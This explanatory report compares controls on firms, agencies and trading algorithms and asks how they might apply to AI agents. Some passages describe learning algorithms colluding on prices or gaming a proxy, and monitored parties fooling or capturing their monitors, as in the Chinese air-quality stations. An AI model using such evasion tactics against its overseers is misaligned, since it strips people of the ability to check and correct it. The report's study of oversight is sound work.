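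Two teams were supposed to be monitoring the trading. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its members were busy phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had found and cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA considered the failings especially serious because it had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018.

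A person made the original error, but the case still fits the definition of a faulty rule because the software carried out a wrong instruction as given. The warnings failed because dismissing them was much quicker than reading them, and a trader who sees long lists of harmless warnings has little reason to expect that one of them matters. The number of warnings shown was therefore a poor measure of how well the trader understood the order. Like the Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications without seeing the reasons for a score, the trader formally approved the decision but lacked the information or the habit needed to question it.

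### How algorithms learned to keep prices high

Staff at Knight and Citigroup noticed a problem within minutes because their firms were building up large, unintended positions. A pricing algorithm that harms customers may give no such sign. It may even make money for the firm that uses it, so the firm has no reason to look for a fault. Competition law generally forbids rival firms to agree on prices, and investigators usually look for evidence that they communicated. Algorithms that learn from experience may reach high prices without any agreement.

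Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market where firms set prices over and over again. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. Here an action is a price, and the situation is the prices that the firms charged last time. After each round, the program updates one entry in its table:

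new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries a random price, and does so less often over time. Nothing in the program refers to rivals or cooperation.

The algorithms consistently learned to set prices above the competitive level. In the main experiment, with two firms and 15 possible prices, they captured about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The algorithms also learned to respond to price cuts in a way that kept prices high over time. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices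 again.

A price war can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at the high price, and one could earn $15 for a day by undercutting the other. If the other responds with a price war in which both earn $6 a day for five days, the first shop gains $5 and then loses $20. A pricing program that has gone through this enough times will estimate a low profit from undercutting, even though no one programmed it with a rule about price wars.

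### Does this happen outside simulations?

Simulated markets differ from real ones in ways that could matter a lot. The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour settled. At one price change every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and real costs and customers would change long before then. Firms could avoid the wait by training their programs in a simulation first, but the programs would then face rivals they had not trained against. In the main experiment, both firms also used the same learning method.

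Economists also disagree about what the programs had learned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes argued in 2021 that prices depend on how a program learns. A program that updates its estimate only for the price it charged may abandon a low price after a few bad experiences and never discover that it has become profitable. If the program also works out what other prices would have earned, prices end up much closer to the competitive level. On this view, some high prices come from poor learning and would disappear with better software. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the two groups had studied programs that explore differently. They maintain that programs that explore randomly do learn genuine collusion, even when they update only the estimate for the price they charged.

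Researchers can tell the two apart by forcing a price cut and seeing whether the rival punishes it, as in the 2020 experiment. An outside regulator would find this hard to do in a real market. Customers pay too much in either case, but better software might fix the first problem and make the second worse.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose software many stations adopted. Stations did not announce when they started using such software, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred the dates from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

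The stations that adopted the software might have differed from the others in ways that also affected their margins. For example, a station facing tougher competition might have been more eager to buy it. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from whether its brand's headquarters had adopted the software, since a brand-wide decision depends less on conditions at any one station.

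Margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. Software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no competitor nearby. In places with two stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if both adopted the software. In an early draft of the study, the average increase was about 9%, and 28% where both of two stations adopted. Margins in that draft began to rise only about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the programs had to learn.

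Two of the study's economists, Clark and Ershov, conclude more cautiously that the software may have weakened competition. The study used price data and did not examine the software, so it cannot show that the programs punished price cuts as the simulated ones did. If competing stations bought from the same supplier, the supplier's design could also have kept prices up without either program learning anything about the other. In an article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to judge. The German evidence makes the risk harder to dismiss, although it covers only one product in one country, where every station can easily see its competitors' prices.

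Learned collusion doesn't fit neatly into the earlier classification. It resembles gaming because the firm gave its program only a score, profit, and the program found the harmful behaviour itself. But the firm wanted profit and got it, so the program did not game the firm. The collusion harmed customers and appeared only where several programs operated in the same market, which makes it an interaction failure. The overseers of the individual programs have no wish to correct it. The competition authority, which oversees them on the public's behalf, cannot inspect the software and may find no agreement to prosecute. LaCroix and Bengio's argument about constraints applies here, since the programs raised profit in a way that a law about agreements did not clearly cover.

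### Algorithms that learn to trade less

Similar learning can affect financial markets. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025) simulated speculators who receive private information about an asset's value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Heavy trading by one speculator makes the price reflect the information sooner, which reduces everyone's profit. As a group, they earn more if each holds back, although any one of them could gain by trading more while the others hold back.

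The programs learned to hold back from heavy trading in two ways. When prices were not too noisy, they used the price as a signal: if it moved so far that another speculator had probably traded heavily, they all traded heavily for a while, much as the pricing programs started price wars. When prices were noisier, they held back because of a bias in how they learned. Heavy trading sometimes lost money through bad luck, after which a program lowered its estimate of how profitable heavy trading was and rarely tried it again. Good luck did not cause a lasting error in the other direction, because a program that overestimated the profit kept trading heavily and soon corrected its estimate.

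The second way resembles the poor learning that Asker and colleagues described, but noise makes it harder to remove. It also needs no threat of punishment, so a regulator looking for signs of retaliation would miss it. In both cases prices carried less information about the asset's value, which harms investors who rely on them. These results come from simulation, and there is no study of real trading programs comparable to the one on German petrol stations.

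In 2026 Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied AI speculators that exploit trend-following investors, who buy an asset because its price has been rising. Economists have long known that a speculator can profit from such investors by buying early to start a rise and selling to them once they join in. Trend-followers treat a rising price as a proxy for good news about the asset, and a speculator who pushes the price up is gaming that proxy. A program that learns from profit alone could discover this tactic without being told to mislead anyone. That would make it harder to apply market manipulation laws that depend on a trader's intent.

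## Which controls worked on agencies and firms?

A scandal rarely shows which remedy works, because the organisation usually changes several things at once. Wells Fargo, for example, eased its sales targets and cracked down on misconduct in the same years. Better evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot who faces a new control, and from natural experiments, in which a lottery or an administrative deadline happens to assign the control in a similar way. Many of the most informative studies come from poorer countries and concern pollution, public works and staff absence.

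### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute had to commission a yearly audit from a certified private firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed a false report. But factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably skipping some of them.

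*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different auditing arrangement at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly, while the other factories paid about 24,000. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'.

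The colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a spike much like the one at eight minutes in the English ambulance records. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

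The factories' average pollution was also lower than under the old system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. These factories had the most to fear from an honest audit, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

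The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Spot checks do little if lenient auditors still win more business, and auditors whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Two years may also be too short to reveal every weakness, since the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

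### Does a certain audit deter theft?

Audits in Gujarat happened every year but were often dishonest. In an Indonesian programme that gave villages money to build roads, government auditors inspected only about 4% of projects. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 of these projects and raised the chance of an audit to 100% in randomly chosen villages, where officials knew in advance that they would be audited. To measure theft without relying on the auditors, he compared what officials said they had spent on each road with independent engineers' estimates of what it should have cost.

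Audits reduced missing spending by just under a third, from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. They did so even though the auditing agency was itself often considered corrupt. But most of the theft continued when an audit was certain. Olken thinks one reason is that the audits mostly uncovered mismanagement, so officials had less to fear from them than one might expect. Some officials also found another way to benefit, by giving more of the paid work to their relatives.

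Olken also tested monitoring by the villagers themselves. Some villages received invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. On average this had little effect. The forms helped only when schools handed them out, which kept them away from local officials. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) later found, in *Monitoring Corruption*, that inviting villagers substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit. The effect disappeared in villages with one, perhaps because people saw less need to keep watch when professionals were coming. An overseer therefore can't assume that the benefits of two controls add up.

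From 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to check how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others facing their first audit in the same round. The lottery made the two groups similar in other ways. In the previously audited municipalities, auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts, such as payments to companies that existed only on paper, but no clear difference in mismanagement, such as storing food badly.

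The studies in Brazil and Indonesia measured different effects, so Brazil's 7.9% reduction isn't directly comparable with Indonesia's larger one. Olken compared an audit that was certain with one that was unlikely. Both groups in Brazil faced the same chance of a future audit, so the 7.9% is only the additional effect of having already been audited, and excludes any deterrent effect the lottery had on everyone. A separate experiment in Brazil was more like Olken's. In 2009 the country's audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

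News of an audit also reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but there was no such effect without local media. Avis and colleagues estimate that the programme saved about 567,000 reais a year per municipality, including these effects on neighbours. That figure is less certain than the fall in corrupt acts, because it assumes that the amount stolen fell in the same proportion.

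The researchers then used an economic model to estimate why corruption fell, and they attribute 72% of the reduction to mayors' fear of legal consequences. Much less came from voters removing corrupt mayors or from mayors worrying about re-election. This fits the finding that an audit raised the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction by about 20%. An audit of this kind works only if courts and police will act on it and whoever is audited minds being punished, and an AI agent may not mind.

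### Measurements the agent cannot edit

Overseers can also prevent agents from altering records. Chinese city leaders' promotions depended partly on air quality, but their own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014, the government automated the system so that stations sent their readings directly to the central government in real time. The instruments that measured PM10, a standard category of airborne particles, did not change.

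*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city changed how it sent its data. True pollution should not jump on the day of the change, so a sudden rise in the readings would suggest earlier under-reporting. Reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the change, but satellite measurements of haze did not jump.

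The rise was even larger in cities that switched exactly on the official deadline, which suggests that it did not come from city leaders choosing a convenient date. The pattern across pollutants also suggests manipulation. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so it was the reading most worth changing. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Of the 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates, 33 showed statistically significant signs of under-reporting.

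The study shows that reporting became more honest, which does not by itself mean that the air became cleaner. Axbard and Deng's *Informed Enforcement* partly fills this gap, finding that real-time monitors led local officials to take more action against polluting firms and to choose their targets better.

Automation made the readings harder to edit, but city leaders still wanted them to be low. Some people sprayed water near the stations to lower the readings, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. So in 2016 the central government took control of the stations from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself, much as the researchers in Gujarat had paid the auditors.

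Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities got around this too, by giving other government contracts to the firms that ran their stations. Among pairs of cities and firms that did any business in those years, the chance of a contract in a given quarter was 12.5% before the reform. After the reform, it rose by 16.6 percentage points more for a city's own monitoring firm than for the other five firms. Once a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings stayed the same. Officials also punished fewer polluters near the stations.

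By a rough calculation, these deals undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that made them. The cities chose when to sign the contracts, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery. But contracts rose only in cities whose leaders were young enough for another promotion, which is hard to explain if the contracts were ordinary business.

Auditors are therefore independent only if the people they audit cannot reward them, directly or indirectly. The Gujarat trial stopped factories from paying their auditors directly, but two years may not have been long enough for the factories to find an indirect way to reward them.

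### A monitor needs someone who will act

Two trials in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India, both involving the charity Seva Mandir, show what happens after monitoring succeeds. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) studied 113 small schools run by the charity, most with a single teacher. In about half of them, chosen at random, a pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day with a camera that had a tamper-proof date and time stamp. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for attending up to ten days and 50 rupees for each day after that. Other teachers received a fixed 1,000 rupees a month, and the charity could in principle dismiss them for poor attendance.

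On unannounced visits, 42% of teachers without cameras were absent, compared with 21% of those with them. A teacher could have met the camera requirement by turning up and doing nothing, which is the kind of gaming the multitask model predicts. However, pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, so at least some of the extra attendance led to extra learning. The trial alone cannot separate the effects of the cameras and the pay because they were introduced together, but the researchers' statistical model suggests that the pay mattered a great deal.

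*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes the second trial, which applied a similar scheme to government nurses at rural health centres. Seva Mandir recorded whether the nurses were present, and the government agreed to punish the worst absentees. Attendance improved sharply at first. After a few months, the local health administration began letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence did not count against them. Eighteen months after the scheme began, it had no effect.

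The nurses' early response shows that they cared about the penalties, and the scheme failed when local officials stopped imposing them. Those officials could excuse the nurses' absences, whereas the charity employed the teachers itself and calculated their pay from the photographs, so nobody with a reason to be lenient could intervene. The two groups also differed in other ways, including that the nurses were government employees and the teachers were not. But the nurses' attendance rose and fell within a single scheme, so the growing number of excuses is the most likely explanation for its failure.

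### When more monitoring goes with worse results

Monitoring can also hinder useful work. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) compared management practices across Nigeria's federal civil service with independent assessments of about 4,700 public projects, such as wells and roads. Completion rates were 18% higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy, and 14% lower where organisations used one standard deviation more incentives and monitoring.

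These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way if managers watch staff more closely when projects are failing. Rasul and Rogger found signs that incentives did the most harm where officials had many tasks and the incentives were poorly targeted, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. The same model may also explain why the teachers' results were so different. A teacher can do almost nothing useful while absent, so attendance is a good thing to reward. An official who manages a building project has to negotiate, plan and solve unexpected problems, and little of that is easy to record.

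### Finding the cheating that nobody reports

All these controls work better if the overseer knows where to look, and statistics can help. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used statistics to detect cheating by Chicago teachers who changed their pupils' answers on standardised tests. They looked for classrooms with two warning signs. One was a large rise in scores that mostly vanished the next year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as a block of identical correct answers to hard questions from pupils who had missed easier ones. Good teaching might produce a large rise, but would rarely produce both signs. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

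An estimate like this could be wrong if honest classrooms sometimes look suspicious. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) reports that the Chicago school system let the researchers check this in 2002 by retesting over 100 classrooms under closer supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms marked as suspicious. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, and so did classrooms chosen at random. The method could therefore distinguish cheats from excellent teachers. The retest was essential, as the road test was in exposing Volkswagen's cars. But the retest only checked classrooms that the method could recognise, and a teacher who knew the warning signs could cheat more carefully, so the estimate of 4% to 5% is a minimum.

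Corporate fraud is usually harder to test for, and exposing it often depends on someone coming forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, while auditors and the SEC, who have a formal duty to find fraud, exposed 10% and 7%. Journalists and industry regulators exposed many of the others.

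Employees often know about a fraud early but have good reasons to stay quiet. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards may help offset these risks. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers, and such claims are especially common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

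Every case in that sample had already come to light. To estimate how many had not, the same economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors in 2002, and investors, journalists and regulators examined them unusually closely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, reason as follows. Let *f* be the share of firms committing fraud, *d* the normal chance of exposure, and *D* the chance for a former Andersen client. If the two groups of firms are equally dishonest, then

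exposed fraud at other firms / exposed fraud at Andersen's clients = *fd* / *fD* = *d*/*D*

The unknown *f* cancels out. Since *D* is at most 1, *d* is at most this ratio. For example, if fraud came to light at 3% of other firms and 9% of Andersen's former clients, the normal chance of exposure would be at most a third.

The real estimate was also about a third, so roughly two frauds go undetected for each one detected. The economists estimated that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a plausible range of 7% to 14%. The true figure is higher if even the closer scrutiny missed some frauds, and lower if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other firms to begin with. The economists looked for signs that the clients were more dishonest and found none, but could not rule it out completely.

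### How strong is the evidence for each control?

The table ranks the controls by the strength of the evidence that they work, strongest first. Ranking them by effect size would give a different order, because independent auditors in Gujarat reduced cheating by a larger proportion than audits did in Indonesia or Brazil.

| Control | Evidence | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Likely or certain audits | A randomised trial in Indonesia and lotteries in Brazil | Auditors who look for theft as well as bad paperwork, and courts or voters who act on what they find |
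| Auditors whom the audited party neither chooses nor pays | A randomised trial in one Indian state, which tested several changes together | Spot checks on the auditors, and no indirect way to reward them |
| Records the agent cannot edit | A randomised trial of cameras and a natural experiment in China | A sensor that is hard to fool, a measure close to the real goal, and consequences that local officials cannot waive |
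| Statistical screening followed by a retest | A test in Chicago that compared suspicious classrooms with others | A second measurement outside the suspect's control |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Comparisons between industries | Insiders who understand what they see and gain more than they lose by reporting it |
| More autonomy and less monitoring | Correlations across Nigerian government organisations | Staff who will do useful work without close supervision |

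I rank audits first because they had effects in the same direction in two countries with different governments, and because engineers in Indonesia measured theft independently of the auditors. Otherwise I would have ranked independent auditors first, because the trial that tested them measured the effect on pollution itself.

The ranking of uneditable records is the most debatable. Very strong evidence shows that they make data more accurate, but whether accurate data improves results depends more on who receives it. The nurses' scheme is the clearest example, because officials made it useless without tampering with the monitor.

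## What stopped trading algorithms faster than people, and would it stop AI agents?

Audits and records that can't be edited improved the conduct of agencies and firms over months or years. But a trading program can ruin its owner within an hour, so exchanges, brokers and regulators adopted controls that act before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Some pause a market or undo trades, and others block an order before it can do harm.

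### The pause that ended the flash crash

In the 2010 flash crash, prices began to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini, the futures contract where the fall had started. The software, called stop logic, checked for chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. When many investors set similar levels, each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

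CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that the software paused trading when the latest price would have started a chain of stop-loss sales that moved the E-mini more than six points, a little over half a percent at that day's prices. The software had also paused E-mini trading several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

A five-second pause gives other programs time to send buy orders, though it is too short for people to diagnose a fault. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure eased and buying interest increased after the pause. The fund company's program, which was at the centre of the crash, kept selling for several more minutes, so the pause worked by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another. That is the right remedy for a failure caused by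 interaction.

The price had been dropping by more than 1% in 15 seconds that afternoon and stabilised straight after the pause, which is hard to attribute to chance. But we can't know what would have happened without the pause, because low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The exchange still uses automatic pauses, typically of 2 to 10 seconds, according to Topstep's *CME Velocity Logic*.

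A pause on one exchange may help less if traders can use another. The New York Stock Exchange had its own system for slowing trade in a share whose price moved sharply, but other exchanges kept trading the same shares at full speed. Some people told the regulators that sell orders had moved to those exchanges and made prices fall further. Others thought the slower trading had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The preliminary report did not resolve the disagreement.

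### Cancelling trades afterwards

After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled flash crash trades made at least 60% away from the earlier price. They had time because buyers and sellers of American shares did not exchange shares and money until three days after a trade.

The cut-off made the remedy uneven. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold for $17 did not. Cancellation could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If a trader had bought a share at $15 and resold it at $30, the exchanges would have cancelled her purchase but not her sale. She would then have owed a share she did not have, and might have had to pay $40 for it. Traders who expect this have less reason to buy during a crash, when the market most needs buyers. The staff of the two regulators wanted the rules for cancelling trades to be more consistent and predictable.

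### Limits that an order cannot pass

Stopping a bad order is better than canceling the trades it causes. In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital later broke. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and reject any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker, rather than its customers, must control these checks. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) lists similar options that an advisory panel considered after the crash, including a maximum order size and a block on orders priced too far from the current market.

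Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average pace, the $2 million limit on Knight's account would have halted the program in about a second if it had been able to stop orders. Knight might have needed a higher limit to leave room for its other positions, but even a $100 million limit would have halted the program in about 40 seconds.

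The limit has to apply to the running total. Knight's faulty server sent many small orders, and a cap on the size of each one would have let them all through. Citigroup's separate limits on each company's shares had the same weakness.

Both hard limits and warnings applied to Citigroup's mistaken order, so their effects can be compared directly. The order system's hard blocks stopped more than half of the order's value, while the warnings, which the trader could dismiss, stopped none of it. Hard limits also block unusual but legitimate orders, so firms tend to loosen them in turbulent markets and may forget to tighten them again, as Citigroup did with one of its thresholds.

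European Union rules in force since 2018 also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and limit how much it can trade at first. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a kill switch used after five minutes would have prevented most of the loss. But somebody has to decide to use it, and Knight's staff tried to repair the running system instead. A kill switch also can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had already bought. The case for kill switches rests mainly on accidents like this one, because a firm that stops a faulty program in time has little reason to publicise it.

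### Price bands for single shares

The futures pause did not directly protect individual shares, some of which went on falling. From June 2010, American exchanges halted trading in a share after a sharp move in its price. In 2013 they began replacing these halts with price bands, which block trades at extreme prices before they happen. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, an evaluation by SEC staff, describe how the bands work. Software takes a share's average price over the previous five minutes, *R*, and allows trades only between

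*R*(1 − *p*) and *R*(1 + *p*)

where *p* is normally 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, they can trade between $38 and $42. Suppose sellers cut their price to $38 and no buyer will pay that much. Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or withdraw the orders at $38. If they don't, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction. The 15 seconds allow a momentary shortage of buyers to pass without a halt.

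Moise and Flaherty compared the bands with the simpler halts they replaced. There were fewer pauses per day for large companies and more for smaller ones. Cancelled trades, which they used as a proxy for erroneous ones, did not fall overall. They fell during the first phase, but just as clearly among shares that the bands did not yet cover, so the bands were probably not the reason. After a pause, prices tended to return to their earlier range, which suggests that many pauses came from a temporary lack of buyers or sellers rather than news about the company. A pause should help in those conditions, but judged by cancelled trades, the bands were not clearly better than the simpler halts.

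### When halts did harm

A disproportionate share of the pauses came in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, from 9:30 to 9:45. On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy had caused a worldwide sell-off. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports the SEC's finding that more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 fell at least 10% below the previous day's close during those 15 minutes. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange also opened late, because staff opened trading by hand and struggled to make sense of the prices.

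Most of the halts that day affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and are themselves traded like a share. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in these funds that morning, about 85% of all halts that day. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this reliably when some of the shares haven't started trading or the fund keeps halting, and some funds traded far below the value of their baskets. Each halt protected one security from extreme prices, but together the halts made related securities harder to value.

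China had a worse experience with the market-wide circuit breaker it introduced on 1 January 2016. The breaker paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies rose or fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. It closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January. DW reports that on 7 January the index took only one minute after the first pause to reach 7%. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night and said its negative effect was bigger than its positive one, according to FinanceAsia's *China suspends circuit-breaker amid market madness*.

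The thresholds were poorly chosen for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, noted that the circuit breaker would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer. The two thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, so after the first pause, investors knew they might soon be unable to sell for the rest of the day. The American equivalent pauses trading at falls of 7% and 13% and closes the market at 20%.

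An investor who expects the market to close has a reason to sell beforehand, and those sales bring the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a circuit breaker. According to MIT Sloan, the paper compares it with an otherwise identical market without one to isolate the circuit breaker's effect. In the model, the price became much more volatile as it approached the threshold, and a halt became more likely than it would have been if the threshold had not influenced trading. An earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), adds that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation.

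Chen and colleagues found support for the model in market data, but the Chinese evidence is mixed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts made the market slower to find the right price and more volatile. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, by one measure, the pull of the upper price limits on individual shares increased sixfold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. That result comes from a small group of shares, and other researchers have found no magnet effect in China. Four days of trading are probably too few to settle the question.

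The magnet effect may also explain why the futures pause worked better. Traders could not easily foresee a pause that depended on other people's stop-loss orders, and a five-second pause gave them little reason to rush to sell before it began. A model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* is consistent with this: halts triggered by volatility had weaker side effects than halts triggered by a price level.

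### What speed changes

Trading programs were already too fast for people to approve each action, so speed is not a new problem, though it is often given as the reason older controls will not work on AI agents. Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second, while an AI agent has to generate an output and wait for a tool to respond before its next step.

The effect of speed depends on which controls are in place. For a fault that does harm at a steady rate, the final damage is roughly

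damage = (1 − *u*) × the smaller of *L* and *r*(*d* + *s*)

Here *r* is the harm done per minute, *d* is the time needed to detect the fault, and *s* is the time then needed to stop it. *L* is a hard limit on the total harm, and *u* is the share of the harm that the overseer can undo. Suppose a faulty program loses $1 million a minute, and its owner needs ten minutes to notice and five to stop it. Without a limit, the owner loses $15 million, or $150 million if the program runs ten times faster. With a hard limit of $5 million, the owner loses $5 million at either speed. If the owner can also reverse 60% of the transactions, the loss falls to $2 million.

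A kill switch reduces only *s*, so it becomes less useful as systems get faster unless detection speeds up too. A hard limit protects equally well at any speed, but only if somebody can define the harm and measure it as it accumulates, which for AI agents is a harder problem than speed.

Requiring a person to approve each action would also limit the damage, but it is rarely practical. If 50 agents each take one action a minute and a reviewer needs two minutes to consider each action, a company needs 100 reviewers working at once. Reviewers under that pressure are likely to click through, as Citigroup's trader did. In investing, review can also take too long to be useful. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) points out that people will struggle to check an AI system's recommendation before other investors take the same opportunity.

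Sarah Breeden, who oversees financial stability at the Bank of England, similarly said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic". The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, argues that the important decision is now how to design the system's limits, not whether to make an individual trade. Brokers have worked this way for years, since the person who sets an order limit decides in advance how to treat millions of orders that nobody will look at.

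### Do an AI agent's actions resemble orders?

Trading may have been unusually easy to control. Every order passes through two gateways, the broker and the exchange. Each order has a standard form that gives the security, the quantity and usually a price. Software can estimate the order's value at once, and exchanges can often cancel the resulting trades.

The trading failures offer some support for this explanation, because several controls failed where one of these conditions was missing. The New York Stock Exchange's slower trading may not have helped because orders could go elsewhere. At Citigroup, a missing price feed disabled the warning that should have shown the order's total value. The price bands performed worst on the morning when traders could not value exchange-traded funds. But China's circuit breaker failed even though its market met the conditions reasonably well, so the conditions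 are not enough without a sensible threshold.

AI agents that trade through a broker face the same conditions as any other trading program. The table covers four other ways companies use agents.

| Action | Does it pass through one gateway? | Does it have a standard form? | Can software measure the harm at once? | Can the overseer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier | Usually, at the bank | Yes | The amount, but not whether the company owed it | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |
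| Changing software | Yes, if every change goes through one code store | The format, but not what the code does | Partly, by running tests | The code, but not what it did while running |
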